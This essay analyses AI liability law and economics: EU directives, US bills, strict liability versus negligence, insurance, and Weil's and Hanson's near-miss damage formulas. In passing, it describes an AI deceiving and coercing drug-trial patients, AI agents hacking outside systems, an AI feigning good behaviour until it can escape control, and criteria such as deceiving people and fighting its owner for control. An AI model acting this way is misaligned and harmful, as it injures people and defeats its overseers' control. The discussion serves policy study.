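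The European Commission's stated concern was that companies were too slow to adopt AI. Its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)496* (2022) opens with a survey of European companies. Among those that planned to use AI but had not started, liability was the most commonly named external obstacle, cited by 43%. These companies worried about being sued over the AI they used, so clearer rules, even strict ones, might have reassured them.

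Even the fault-based draft met resistance. Insurance Europe, which represents insurers, objected in its *Key messages on European Commission's proposal on the AI Liability Directive* that the test for ordering disclosure was too vague and would encourage litigation. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the draft because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Abungu and his co-author had reasonably cited the draft as evidence that lawmakers resist strict liability, but its withdrawal also shows that a milder rule can fail.

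Europe adopted the stricter of its two proposals, the revised Product Liability Directive, in October 2024. It replaces the 1985 directive that followed thalidomide. The new directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, and victims do not have to prove fault. Member states must apply it to products put on the market after December 9, 2026.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)495* (2022) lists aims for the revision such as making complex cases easier to prove, keeping a fair balance between manufacturers and injured people, and improving legal certainty. The reasons had little to do with the danger of AI. Legislators were updating a strict liability rule that had applied to manufacturers for decades, so nobody had to justify strict liability again.

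Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect, and the victim does not need to propose an alternative design. A court must presume a defect if an "obvious malfunction" in ordinary use caused the damage, unless the producer rebuts the presumption. This presumption resembles Ramakrishnan's inference but is stronger because it is mandatory. The directive also removes the old optional cap on a producer's total liability. Producers generally keep the defense that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, but it would not help much in the mushroom case because chatbots are already known to make mistakes.

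The family might still lose because, under the directive's preamble, information is not a product. In a 2021 case under the old directive, an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice was injured, but the EU's highest court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. European courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's answer is more like faulty software or the newspaper's bad advice.

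The directive also does not cover some harms that the withdrawn draft would have covered. The law firm Covington & Burling lists discrimination and purely financial loss among them. Because Hugging Face is a business, it could not use the directive to recover the cost of a break-in.

### Bills in Congress

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the surest way to make AI safe is to hold its creators "liable for what they build and generate", as Stanciuc reports. Read literally, this is strict liability. But Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Under existing law, liability for harm caused by a frontier model mostly depends on negligence. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told Axios that courts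 are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful.

The AI LEAD Act would treat AI as a product nationwide. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. The bill (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025) would let people sue a developer on four grounds: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, and a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" in foreseeable use.

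The design claim is based on fault. The claimant must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that a reasonable alternative design existed. The claimant does not have to prove an alternative if the design is "manifestly unreasonable", a phrase the bill does not define.

The claim for a dangerous defect looks much stricter. A developer would be liable even if it had "exercised all possible care", wording that closely follows the rule Prosser wrote into the second Restatement in the 1960s. The bill does not expressly require an alternative design for this claim. If courts applied the wording literally to a chatbot's design, the dinner guest's family would have a good chance. But courts have often read the 1960s wording as requiring a comparison of costs and benefits, and could do so again.

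The bill's findings mention teenagers who died after a chatbot exploited them, but not catastrophes. Its definition of AI is broad enough to include ordinary software that makes recommendations. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025), Hawley argued that parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car and asked, "Why should AI be treated any differently?" The sponsors also emphasized, in a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee, that the bill prescribes no particular safety steps and leaves companies free to innovate.

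A year later, Hawley proposed a weaker rule, even though the harm was more alarming. By late September 2026, developers had disclosed several cases in which their models hacked outside companies and government websites. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, then announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Recklessness means ignoring a serious risk that one knows about, so it is harder to prove than negligence. Stanciuc describes the developer's duty as putting reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills, which is closer to ordinary negligence, but a careful developer would not be liable under either standard.

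The Act would still help some victims who have no good claim today. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a model repeatedly enters a company's database without damaging it, and the company spends heavily to investigate and protect itself. The company can't recover those costs under tort law, and the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acted on its own. Hugging Face is in much the same position, but under the Act it could argue that OpenAI was reckless to let the evaluation continue after the June 27 alert.

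At a hearing that Hawley chaired the day before the announcement, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. Republicans on the panel other than Hawley mostly talked about other subjects. Rick Scott and Joni Ernst both stressed that the United States must not fall behind China, and Ernst acknowledged the fears about AI but insisted that "we must continue to innovate", Roll Call reports.

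Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, released in draft on October 7, 2026, comes closest to full strict liability. According to Stanciuc, it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, describes it as a way to make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm. The dinner guest was a third party, but a chatbot that only answers questions may not count as an agent.

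In June, Trahan had backed a different draft, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026). The Hugging Face breach came between the two drafts and may have made liability more attractive to her, even though nobody was physically hurt.

Some members of Congress want to protect developers instead. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed in 2025, would protect developers from some civil claims. In exchange, they would have to publish their models' specifications, while doctors, lawyers and other professionals would remain responsible for checking the AI tools they use, according to PYMNTS. The Trump America AI Act, a Senate discussion draft from March 2026, would impose a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm and override some state AI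 laws, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

### Bills in the states

New Jersey Assembly bill A5607 would set content and privacy requirements for chatbots and expressly allow products liability claims against their providers. Members introduced it on October 5, 2026, and a committee approved it two weeks later. By November 9 it was with the Appropriations Committee, according to EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*. The bill would settle whether a chatbot is a product, but the dinner guest's family would presumably still have to prove a defect.

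Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358 does not fit neatly among the five rules. It would make a developer liable, however careful it had been, for harm to someone who was not using the model if the same behavior by a human would be a tort. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, gives an example from his work on the bill. A user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent secretly steals people's identities through fake emails. To hold the developer liable, the victims would need to prove that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended the theft or could reasonably have foreseen it.

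The dinner guest's claim would depend on whether a person who gave the same answer about the mushrooms would have been careless. If even an expert could have made the mistake from that photograph, the developer would owe nothing. If a competent person would have refused to answer without seeing the stem, the developer would pay, unless the host should have known better than to trust a chatbot. The developer is strictly liable under this rule, but only when the model's behavior falls short of a standard of care. Ramakrishnan thinks judges would hesitate to hold developers liable for a model's "torts" in this way without a statute.

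The bill was in committee in June 2025 and does not appear to have passed. Another 2025 proposal, California's SB 813, would instead have shielded developers from some claims if they followed approved third-party safety standards, according to AI Frontiers.

### The reasons lawmakers give

| Measure | Rule | Latest stage | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament resolution | Strict for high-risk AI, presumed fault for the rest | Nonbinding, 2020 | Compensation rules suited to digital technology |
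| AI Liability Directive | Fault, with easier proof | Withdrawn, 2025 | Encouraging use of AI, then no prospect of agreement |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | Strict once the victim proves a defect | Law, applies from December 2026 | Easier proof and legal certainty |
| AI LEAD Act | Products liability, partly based on fault | Sent to Senate committee, September 2025 | Deaths of teenagers, predictable rules |
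| AI Agent Accountability Act | Recklessness or lack of reasonable limits | Announced October 2026 | Hacking by AI agents |
| CLAIM Act | Liability despite reasonable care | Draft, October 2026 | Making it easier for victims to sue |
| New Jersey A5607 | Products liability for chatbots | Approved by one committee, October 2026 | Consumer protection |
| Rhode Island SB 358 | Liability if a human would have committed a tort | In committee, June 2025 | Harm for which nobody is liable |
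| RISE Act | Partial shield for developers | Proposed 2025 | Innovation |

No American bill in the table appears to have become law. Their sponsors usually pointed to harm that had already happened, such as suicides and hacking, which fits the claim that lawmakers respond to visible harm. But greater danger did not always lead them to a stricter rule. Hawley included a strict liability claim in his bill on defective AI products but required recklessness in his hacking bill, perhaps because it also carries criminal penalties, which usually require proof of a guilty mind.

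The opponents' stated reasons fit the argument less well. They cite competition with China, innovation, the cost of litigation, or the adequacy of existing law, none of which is a claim that AI's danger is unproven. The Commission's decision to review strict liability later is a partial exception.

Legislators' stated reasons are imperfect evidence of their motives. A senator who expected AI to cause a catastrophe would probably not put the race with China first, so legislators may object partly because they doubt the danger, even if they never say so. Lobbying may also influence their objections. The public record cannot separate these motives, but it shows that better proof of danger would not answer several of the stated objections.

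The legal scholar Kevin Frazier argued in AI Frontiers that heavy reliance on tort law may be premature because norms around AI are still forming and people do not yet fully understand the technology. He also feared that fifty sets of state rules would burden small companies and weaken America's lead in AI.

Weil replied that disagreement about risk is a reason to prefer liability. A safety regulation imposes its costs at once, so legislators must first agree that the danger justifies them. Under strict liability, a developer pays only for harm that occurs, so a legislator who thinks the risk is small should expect the rule to cost little. This is a good argument for choosing strict liability over regulation, but a majority must still enact it, and developers who expect many ordinary lawsuits will oppose it whatever they think about catastrophes.

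The argument works better for a bill like the Future of Life Institute's, which covers only mass harm. A developer that considers such harm nearly impossible could not easily claim that the bill would ruin its business. But the first disaster the bill covers could leave a developer owing far more than it owns.

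## Whether strict liability gives better incentives when losses exceed a firm's assets

The economic case for strict liability concerns what companies do before an accident. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares the two rules by the benefits people get from their activities, minus the cost of precautions and the harm that accidents still cause. Strict liability does better by this measure when victims can do little to protect themselves and the company can pay for all the harm it causes. A catastrophe caused by AI could easily cost more than the developer owns, in which case a negligence rule may make the developer more careful.

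### Care and activity

A strictly liable company gains from any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, including precautions that courts don't know about. The court needs to know only who caused the harm and how large it was. Under negligence, a company has no legal reason to take a precaution that courts cannot check, such as replacing the old crane in Shavell's example.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that negligence would require developers to follow only well-established safety practices, while a strictly liable developer would profit from inventing better ones. This difference matters for AI because nobody knows how to make very capable models reliably safe.

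The second advantage of strict liability is that it controls the activity level. In an example from Shavell, driving carefully costs a driver $50 of effort per trip, and a carefully driven trip still causes $70 of expected harm to other people. Each trip therefore costs society $120 and should happen only if it is worth more than that to the driver. A strictly liable driver bears both costs and makes only those trips. Under negligence, a careful driver bears only the $50 and so also makes trips worth $60 or $100, which cost society more than they are worth.

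For a company, the same effect works through prices. If taxi drivers had to pay for every pedestrian they hit, they would raise their fares and people would take fewer rides. A strictly liable AI developer would also charge more for risky services, and its customers would buy fewer of them.

The argument is strongest when the victims are strangers to the business. Shavell shows that if diners knew the risk of food poisoning at each restaurant, they would avoid the dangerous ones and no liability rule would be needed. If they knew only the average risk, a restaurant would gain nothing by keeping a cleaner kitchen. Chatbot users are probably closer to the second group. Someone killed by a pathogen designed with a model's help may be a stranger who never used the model.

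Shavell also proved that no rule based on care and harm can give both injurers and victims the right activity level, because each would have to bear the whole loss. If drivers pay for every accident, careful pedestrians have no legal reason to walk less. This is a minor problem for most AI catastrophes, since victims could do little to avoid them. The activity-level argument is also weak if ordinary care would remove nearly all the danger, as judges usually assume when they refuse to impose strict liability.

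Strict liability also depends on tracing the harm to the company, and Ramakrishnan points out that this can reward riskier releases. A developer that runs its model for customers can log how they use it. If it publishes the weights instead, the victims of a cyberattack may be unable to prove which model the attacker used. This gives developers a reason to publish the weights under either rule, but under negligence a court may find a developer careless for choosing the riskier kind of release without a good reason.

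### Whether negligence can reach the decision to release

Weil expects that negligence law will not cover the decision whether to release a model. According to Ramakrishnan, Weil added in July 2026 that if a model does harm in a way that current science could neither predict nor prevent, a court cannot name a precaution the developer should have taken.

Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk is itself careless, and that courts already treat some decisions this way. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is "too harmful to be used by anyone". In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a cricket ball hit out of a ground, Lord Reid said that if people could not play cricket there without creating a substantial risk, they should not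 play there at all. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by arguing that a model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent, and a jury would probably be unsympathetic to that defense. The developers instead said that they had taken reasonable precautions.

This answer works well for a model that nobody should have released. It works less well for a model that is useful to millions of people but carries a small risk of disaster, because such a model is unlike a drug that is too harmful for anyone. If a jury finds the release reasonable, the developer pays nothing for the remaining harm, however many people use the model. Shavell's point about the amount of an activity therefore still holds, but Weil's stronger claim that negligence cannot apply to the release decision does not.

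### Benefits that the developer is not paid for

Strict liability makes a firm pay for all the harm it causes, but the firm may not be paid for all the good it does. The unpaid part is called an externalized benefit. Shavell gives the example of a blasting job that causes $5,000 of harm and also brings $1,000 of benefits to the community. The firm should pay the difference, $4,000. Strict liability charges it $5,000, which is $1,000 too much. Negligence charges a careful firm nothing, which is $4,000 too little.

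If the outside benefits were $4,000 instead, the right charge would be $1,000, and negligence would come closer to it than strict liability. Shavell accepts that either rule can be better, depending on the amounts. He proposes combining strict liability with a subsidy equal to the outside benefits, which gives exactly the right charge in both cases.

Ramakrishnan thinks that AI models, like computers and the internet, produce large benefits that their makers cannot capture. He imagines a chatbot that helps doctors diagnose patients. One day it suggests a plausible but wrong diagnosis, and the patient dies. A strictly liable developer would pay for every such death but would receive only its usual fee when the chatbot saved a life. It might withdraw the product, as vaccine makers have probably done because of their exposure to lawsuits. Or it might sell only to businesses and avoid the general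 public, some of whom have mental health problems.

An English judge gave the traditional reply in *Powell v. Fall* (1880), reasoning that the public is better off without a dangerous machine if the profits from it cannot cover the damage it does. That reasoning is sound only if the owner's profits measure all the good the machine does.

Weil's reply is closer to Shavell's. Governments can reward the benefits of AI directly through grants, tax credits and prizes for the kinds of development that produce them, and Congress has already allocated billions of dollars to such subsidies. He sees no need to also excuse developers from paying for part of the harm they cause. That would be a badly targeted subsidy, because developers with more dangerous models would save more.

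Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change how a model responds to a particular question. Suppose a user asks about the safe dose of a common medicine. Answering earns the developer one cent and gives the user help worth a dollar more than they pay. It also causes five cents of expected harm, because a few people will use the information to hurt themselves. The model should answer, but a strictly liable developer would lose four cents per answer on average and would train it to refuse.

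A billion-dollar grant for medical AI would not help, because the developer would keep the money whether or not the model answered this question. The government would have to pay more than four cents for each answer of this kind and know which kinds of answers to pay for. It could instead reimburse developers for damages they had paid. But Ramakrishnan considers that effectively a public compensation scheme, and he sees no reason to make victims sue a developer before they can claim from the government.

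He is right that no legislature is likely to set a price for individual answers. But his best examples involve ordinary harms, and some proposals for strict liability cover only catastrophes. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would rarely affect the question about medicine, unless a developer's models caused a hundred deaths within a year. Outside benefits would still matter for the most dangerous capabilities. A developer that published a model with strong hacking skills would have to pay for the worst attacks, but would receive nothing from most of the companies that used the model to protect themselves.

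Weil expects liability mostly to push developers toward measures that reduce risk without giving up much of the benefit. That is plausible where such measures exist, but for hacking skills the benefit and the danger come from the same ability. Courts can weigh the two under negligence law, but Ramakrishnan concedes that negligence law can also make developers too cautious, because they will fear mistaken verdicts and legal costs. He wants judges to dismiss weak cases early.

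### When the company cannot pay

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, starts from a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. This person will treat that harm as a $30,000 loss, because nobody can collect more. A company in the same position will take too few precautions and take on too many risky projects.

The two rules affect such a company differently. Let *y* be its assets, *L* the loss from an accident, *x* its spending on precautions and *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident at that level of spending. Society does best when *x* + *p*(*x*)*L* is as small as possible. If *y* is less than *L*, a strictly liable company instead minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*, so it undervalues every precaution.

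Under negligence the company can also lose no more than its assets, *y*, but it can avoid liability by spending the amount on care that the court requires, *x*\*. It will spend *x*\* if that is less than the lowest combined cost of care and expected liability it could reach by spending less. Negligence can therefore produce full care where strict liability would not, if the company's assets fall only somewhat short of the loss. A company with very few assets will spend less than the court requires and take the same inadequate care under both rules.

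Ramakrishnan uses this result to argue against strict liability for catastrophic AI harm. In the more detailed of his two examples, a developer has assets of $5 billion and could cause an accident costing $200 billion. It can take no precautions or choose one of three safety regimes:

| Safety regime | Cost of regime | Risk of accident | Total cost to society | Total cost to the firm under strict liability |
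|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

Society's total cost is the cost of the regime plus the risk multiplied by $200 billion. The firm multiplies the risk by only $5 billion, because that is the most it can lose. The comprehensive regime is best for society, but a strictly liable firm chooses the basic one because it minimizes the firm's own total cost.

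Now suppose that negligence applies and the advanced regime counts as reasonable care. The firm can spend $50 million and owe nothing after an accident. It would expect to lose $60 million with the basic regime, so it chooses the advanced one. Society's expected cost falls by $960 million.

If a court accepts only the comprehensive regime as reasonable care, the firm must spend $200 million to escape liability. It would rather spend $10 million on the basic regime, be negligent and risk bankruptcy. The firm would choose the advanced regime if the court accepted that as reasonable care, so demanding the best precautions results in weaker ones.

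Ramakrishnan writes that negligence gives this developer a significant incentive to adopt both of the stronger regimes, depending on how closely courts track the reductions in risk. His figures support this for the advanced regime but not for the comprehensive one, even when the verdict is uncertain. If courts would certainly find the basic regime careless, the firm will buy the advanced one as long as courts are more than 60% likely to find it careful. The firm will never buy the comprehensive regime, which costs $200 million even if it guarantees a win in court.

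The advantage of negligence also depends on the firm's assets. If the advanced regime is enough to escape liability, negligence does better than strict liability only for firms with assets between $4 billion and $8 billion. Poorer firms choose the same regime under both rules. Under strict liability, firms with at least $8 billion also choose the advanced regime, and firms with at least $37.5 billion choose the comprehensive one, even though a firm with $37.5 billion could not pay for a $200 billion accident. Under negligence, no firm goes beyond the advanced regime, because the court doesn't require it to.

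A firm with $5 billion is small for this industry. According to Ramakrishnan, a handful of companies are together spending hundreds of billions of dollars. Strict liability could lead a rich developer to take better precautions than a lenient negligence standard would. This would change if the possible accident were much worse and the developer could control how severe it was. In Ramakrishnan's simpler example, a developer with less than $1 trillion chooses between a 1% risk of a $1 trillion accident and a 1% risk of a $5 trillion accident. Strict liability gives it no reason to choose the smaller one, since either would bankrupt it.

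He adds that a negligence rule strengthens the position of cautious people inside a company. Its chief lawyer can tell the executives that good testing and safeguards might save the company from insolvency, an argument that would be unavailable under strict liability. The fault-based rule that Abungu and his co-author prefer would preserve this incentive, because a developer that can prove it was careful avoids liability.

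### What the example assumes

The calculation assumes that the firm is indifferent to risk, and so cares only about the average cost, that it has no insurance, and that it knows in advance what the court will require. The calculation also leaves out reputation, criminal penalties and the future profits that bankruptcy would destroy, which would all give the firm more reason to be careful.

Each regime's cost is treated as a total. If it were instead added to the cost of the previous regime, the advanced regime would cost $60 million in all, and the firm would be indifferent between it and the basic regime even under a negligence rule.

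The case for negligence also assumes that a negligent firm pays for every accident. In negligence law, however, the claimant must show that the missing precaution would have prevented the harm, which Weil has raised as an obstacle for victims of AI. The basic regime leaves a 1% risk of an accident, and the advanced regime would halve it. If courts could tell which accidents the advanced regime would have prevented, a firm using the basic regime would expect to pay $25 million in damages instead of $50 million. Its total cost would then be $35 million, less than the $50 million price of the advanced regime, so it would choose the basic regime under both rules. The advantage of negligence therefore depends on courts failing to draw this distinction, though a jury might indeed not draw it after a catastrophe.

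Shavell's 1986 model also treats care as effort instead of money. The later article *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability can lead to more care than negligence if care costs money. Shavell explains in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) that money spent on precautions is no longer available to pay victims, so precautions cost less for a firm that might go bankrupt. He notes that the effect is small if an accident is unlikely. In the example, it lowers the strictly liable firm's total by at most $250,000 and changes none of its choices.

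Even when negligence improves the firm's precautions, it does not lead the firm to decide correctly whether to build the model at all. With the advanced regime, the firm counts a cost of $50 million, while society's expected cost is $1.05 billion. Strict liability does little better, since the firm counts only $60 million of an expected $2.01 billion. In theory, the main advantage of strict liability over negligence is that it controls the level of activity, but this advantage almost disappears when the possible loss is forty times the firm's assets.

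### How compulsory insurance changes the result

A firm like this would not buy full insurance voluntarily, because most of the premium would cover losses that it could otherwise leave to its victims. Legislators could require it to insure against the full $200 billion before it releases a model.

Suppose the insurer can observe the firm's precautions and charges a premium equal to the expected loss. The premium would be $4 billion with no precautions, $2 billion with the basic regime, $1 billion with the advanced regime and $200 million with the comprehensive one. The firm also pays for the precautions, so its total cost under each regime is the same as society's. It chooses the comprehensive regime, for a total of $400 million, and builds the model only if it expects to earn more than that.

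Smaller policies could also help. Shavell shows that when insurers can observe care, a firm behaves as though both its own assets and the insurance money were at stake. A policy of about $10 billion, which Weil gives as the usual ceiling, would put roughly $15 billion at stake in the example. A strictly liable firm would then choose the advanced regime. It would choose the same regime under negligence if that were enough to escape liability. With $37.5 billion at stake, a strictly liable firm would choose the comprehensive regime. In this example, insurance can therefore lead the firm to take the right precautions without covering the whole catastrophe, though the firm would still be too willing to build the model.

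These results depend on the insurer being able to observe the firm's precautions. If it cannot, spending more on safety will not lower the premium, and a fully insured firm loses nothing in an accident, so the firm would take no precautions. An insurer that expected this would charge $4 billion. That premium would still stop the firm from building most models, but any it did build would be more dangerous than if it had no insurance. Without insurance, it would at least have chosen the basic regime.

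Shavell expects insurers to verify safety equipment more easily than good conduct. An AI insurer could confirm that a developer had run certain tests or restricted access to a model's weights. It would find it harder to predict how staff would respond to a warning like OpenAI's June 27 alert. Insurers could demand access to the developer's records and systems, which victims do not have before they sue. Insurers would therefore probably see more in advance than a court does, but not everything.

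If insurers could not see well enough how careful developers were, legislators could require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets. This would not weaken a developer's reasons to be careful, but Shavell points out that it would exclude some firms that ought to operate. A $37.5 billion minimum would bar the firm in the example even if its model were worth far more than the $400 million it would cost society. Compulsory insurance is less likely to exclude a worthwhile firm if the firm can borrow against its future profits to pay the premium. Regulators could also require the comprehensive regime directly, but they would have to know it was the right one, and the firm would still not pay for the remaining risk.

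Weil favors compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could not legally deploy a model unless it found affordable insurance or raised enough capital from investors to cover the risk without it. The insurer would judge the risk more cautiously than the developer, and the developer would start paying for that risk before any accident happened. For losses that no policy could cover, Weil relies on punitive damages for near misses.

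Compulsory insurance with premiums that reflect precautions would also correct a firm's incentives to take care under negligence. If the comprehensive regime were the legal standard, the firm would spend $200 million on it and owe no premium, because it would not be liable for an accident. Victims would bear the remaining $200 million of expected harm. Under strict liability the firm would pay for both, a total of $400 million. A developer that expected to earn $300 million from a model would therefore build it under negligence but not under strict liability. Negligence would give the better result if the model also brought other people more than $100 million of benefits that they did not pay for, and strict liability would if it brought them less.

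## Calculating a charge for losses beyond bankruptcy

An insurer can charge a developer only for losses that the insurer would have to pay. For a larger loss, someone has to price the risk and collect the money while the developer can still pay and the courts still work. Weil and the economist Robin Hanson propose collecting it after a smaller accident. A tax, or a fee that the researcher Cristian Trout has proposed, would collect it before any accident.

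### Weil's punitive damages

Weil builds on an older argument that Shavell and A. Mitchell Polinsky made about punitive damages. Suppose each leak from a factory does $1 million of harm, but victims can trace only one leak in four to the factory. If the factory pays $1 million whenever it loses in court, it pays an average of $250,000 per leak. Polinsky and Shavell would have the court award $4 million, so that on average the factory pays for all the harm. In general, the award should equal the harm divided by the chance that the injurer has to pay, whether or not the injurer was malicious or reckless.

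After a large enough catastrophe, the developer has no chance of paying in full, so no multiplier can help. Weil therefore attaches the charge to a smaller accident. In his main example, an AI system running a trial of a risky new drug cannot find enough willing patients, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some of them become ill. This failure showed that the system was misaligned and hurt a limited number of people, but the developer could not have been sure in advance that the harm would be so limited.

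Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the formula for each claimant's punitive award:

*S* = *N* × (*CP* / *CT*) × (*EP* / *EA*)

- *S* is the claimant's punitive damages.
- *N* is the total expected harm from the defendant's conduct that no court could make it pay for.
- *CP* is the claimant's compensatory damages.
- *CT* is the total expected harm that courts could make the defendant pay for.
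- *EP* is an elasticity, which measures how far precautions against the claimant's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. If halving the one would halve the other, *EP* is 1. If halving the injury would cut the catastrophic risk by only 10%, *EP* is 0.2.
- *EA* is the average of that elasticity over all the harms that courts could compensate.

Weil supposes that a hundred patients in the drug trial each suffer $100,000 of harm, and that the jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. *N* is then $2 billion. If every injury is equally related to the catastrophe, the developer owes each patient a hundredth of *N*, or $20 million, on top of the $100,000.

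The elasticities matter when a system hurts people in different ways. Suppose half the harm fell on patients whom the system deceived, with an elasticity of 1, and half on patients who got the wrong dose through an ordinary software fault, with an elasticity of 0.2. The deceived patients would share about $1.67 billion and the others about $333 million. The total is still $2 billion, and would be even if every injury were only faintly connected to the catastrophe, because the formula uses relative elasticities.

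The result also depends heavily on *CT* being the *expected* harm. If there were only a 10% chance that the system would hurt anyone in this way, the expected harm would be $1 million instead of $10 million, and the formula would give $200 million per patient, or $20 billion in all. A 10% chance of paying $20 billion costs the developer $2 billion on average, which is the full value of the risk, as Polinsky and Shavell would want.

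However, Weil later treats *CT* as the harm the system actually did, and his $20 million award uses that figure. On this reading, the developer expects to pay only $200 million, a tenth of the value of the risk it created. It could also halve that sum by halving the chance of a near miss, without making a catastrophe less likely. Dividing by the chance of a near miss removes this incentive, because the award rises as near misses become rarer.

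A jury would estimate *N* after the near miss, with help from expert witnesses on both sides. It would have to judge the risk as it would have appeared to a reasonable person who had the developer's information when the model was trained or released. Weil suggests that evaluators such as METR could list the ways the model might cause a catastrophe and estimate, for each, the chance that the model is capable of it, the chance that a capable model would do it, and the harm that would result. Multiplying the three figures for each item and adding the products gives a minimum for *N*, since the list may omit some dangers.

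Weil is less clear about how far the accident itself should change the estimate. In his essay, he writes that evaluators should not let the fact that the accident happened change their probabilities. He told Filan that a jury can learn from how the system failed, since this may reveal what the developer should have known. The two statements are compatible, but a jury that has just heard how an AI tricked people into a dangerous drug trial may struggle to apply both.

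### How large the award would be

In the same interview, Weil imagined a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of causing human extinction. These figures are illustrations, not estimates for any real model. At $10 million a life, the first risk has an expected cost of $1 billion. Killing all 8 billion people would cost $80,000 trillion, so the extinction risk has an expected cost of $80 billion. *N* is therefore $81 billion, nearly all of it from the less likely event. It would be larger if the jury counted future generations.

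If there is a 10% chance that a near miss will happen first, the award must be ten times *N*, or $810 billion. The result depends heavily on the extinction estimate:

| Chance of extinction | Expected harm from both risks (*N*) | Award after a near miss with a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | $9 billion | $90 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | $81 billion | $810 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $801 billion | $8.01 trillion |

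An award of $810 billion could itself bankrupt the developer, which is the problem that the method was supposed to solve.

The method's limit follows from simple algebra. Let *q* be the chance of a near miss and *A* the most that the developer could pay, including any insurance that covers such an award. Charging for the whole risk requires an award of *N*/*q*. The developer cannot pay more than *A*, so *N*/*q* must be no larger than *A*, which means that

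*N* ≤ *qA*.

A developer can be charged for expected uncollectable harm only up to the chance of a near miss multiplied by its assets. The true limit is slightly lower because the developer must also pay compensatory damages. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with $5 billion in assets and a 10% chance of a near miss could pay for at most $500 million of expected harm, which is half the cost of a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths.

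Weil expresses the limit as the ratio of near misses to catastrophes. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can account for harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable sum. He thinks a ratio of ten would probably be too low. If the largest insurance policies cover about $10 billion, the figure he uses, a ratio of 1,000 would be just enough to account for a million deaths, and extinction would require a ratio of 8 million. The ratio also overstates what the method can do when a catastrophe is fairly likely, because a developer can go bankrupt only once. Even if a near miss were certain, *N* could not exceed *A*.

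Beyond this limit, the charge rewards the wrong precautions. Suppose a developer has $100 billion and creates the $81 billion risk above. If the developer made extinction 80% less likely, *N* would fall to $17 billion and the award from $810 billion to $170 billion. A near miss would still bankrupt the developer, so it would gain nothing. But halving the chance of a near miss would save it $5 billion on average. Weil told Filan that he worries about developers eliminating near misses without making a catastrophe less likely, which would be profitable for a developer in this position.

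Some catastrophes might give no warning, and Weil accepts in *The limits of liability* (2024) that his method would not work for them. An AI system that understood its situation might behave well until it had a good chance of escaping human control, and so produce few near misses.

A proposal in Lawfare would increase the money available by making all frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damages that one of them could not pay. It is modeled on state associations that cover claims when an insurer fails. If the same rule applied to punitive awards for near misses, *A* would be the whole industry's assets. Developers would then have a reason to watch one another, but *q* would still limit how much of the risk they paid for.

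### Hanson's formula

Hanson wanted a policy that did not depend on his own or anyone else's estimate of the risk. "Foom" is a nickname for an AI improving itself very quickly, and in the worst version it escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. In *Foom Liability*, Hanson says he worries less about this than some people do. He reasons that a disaster with so many specific features should have many near misses that share only some of them. He would make developers strictly liable for such accidents and set the total damages at

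*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*<sup>*k*</sup>

Here *H* is the harm to the victims, *M* is a fixed sum greater than zero, and *F* is a fixed number greater than one. The exponent *k* is how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm:

1. The AI was improving itself.
2. It was acting as an agent.
3. It could do a wide range of tasks.
4. It deceived people intentionally.
5. Its owner monitored it negligently.
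6. Its values had changed greatly.
7. It fought its owner for control of itself.
8. It stole property from someone other than its owner.

Lawmakers would presumably set *M* and *F* in advance. After an accident, the jury would measure the harm and count the conditions, and it would not need an estimate of how likely extinction was.

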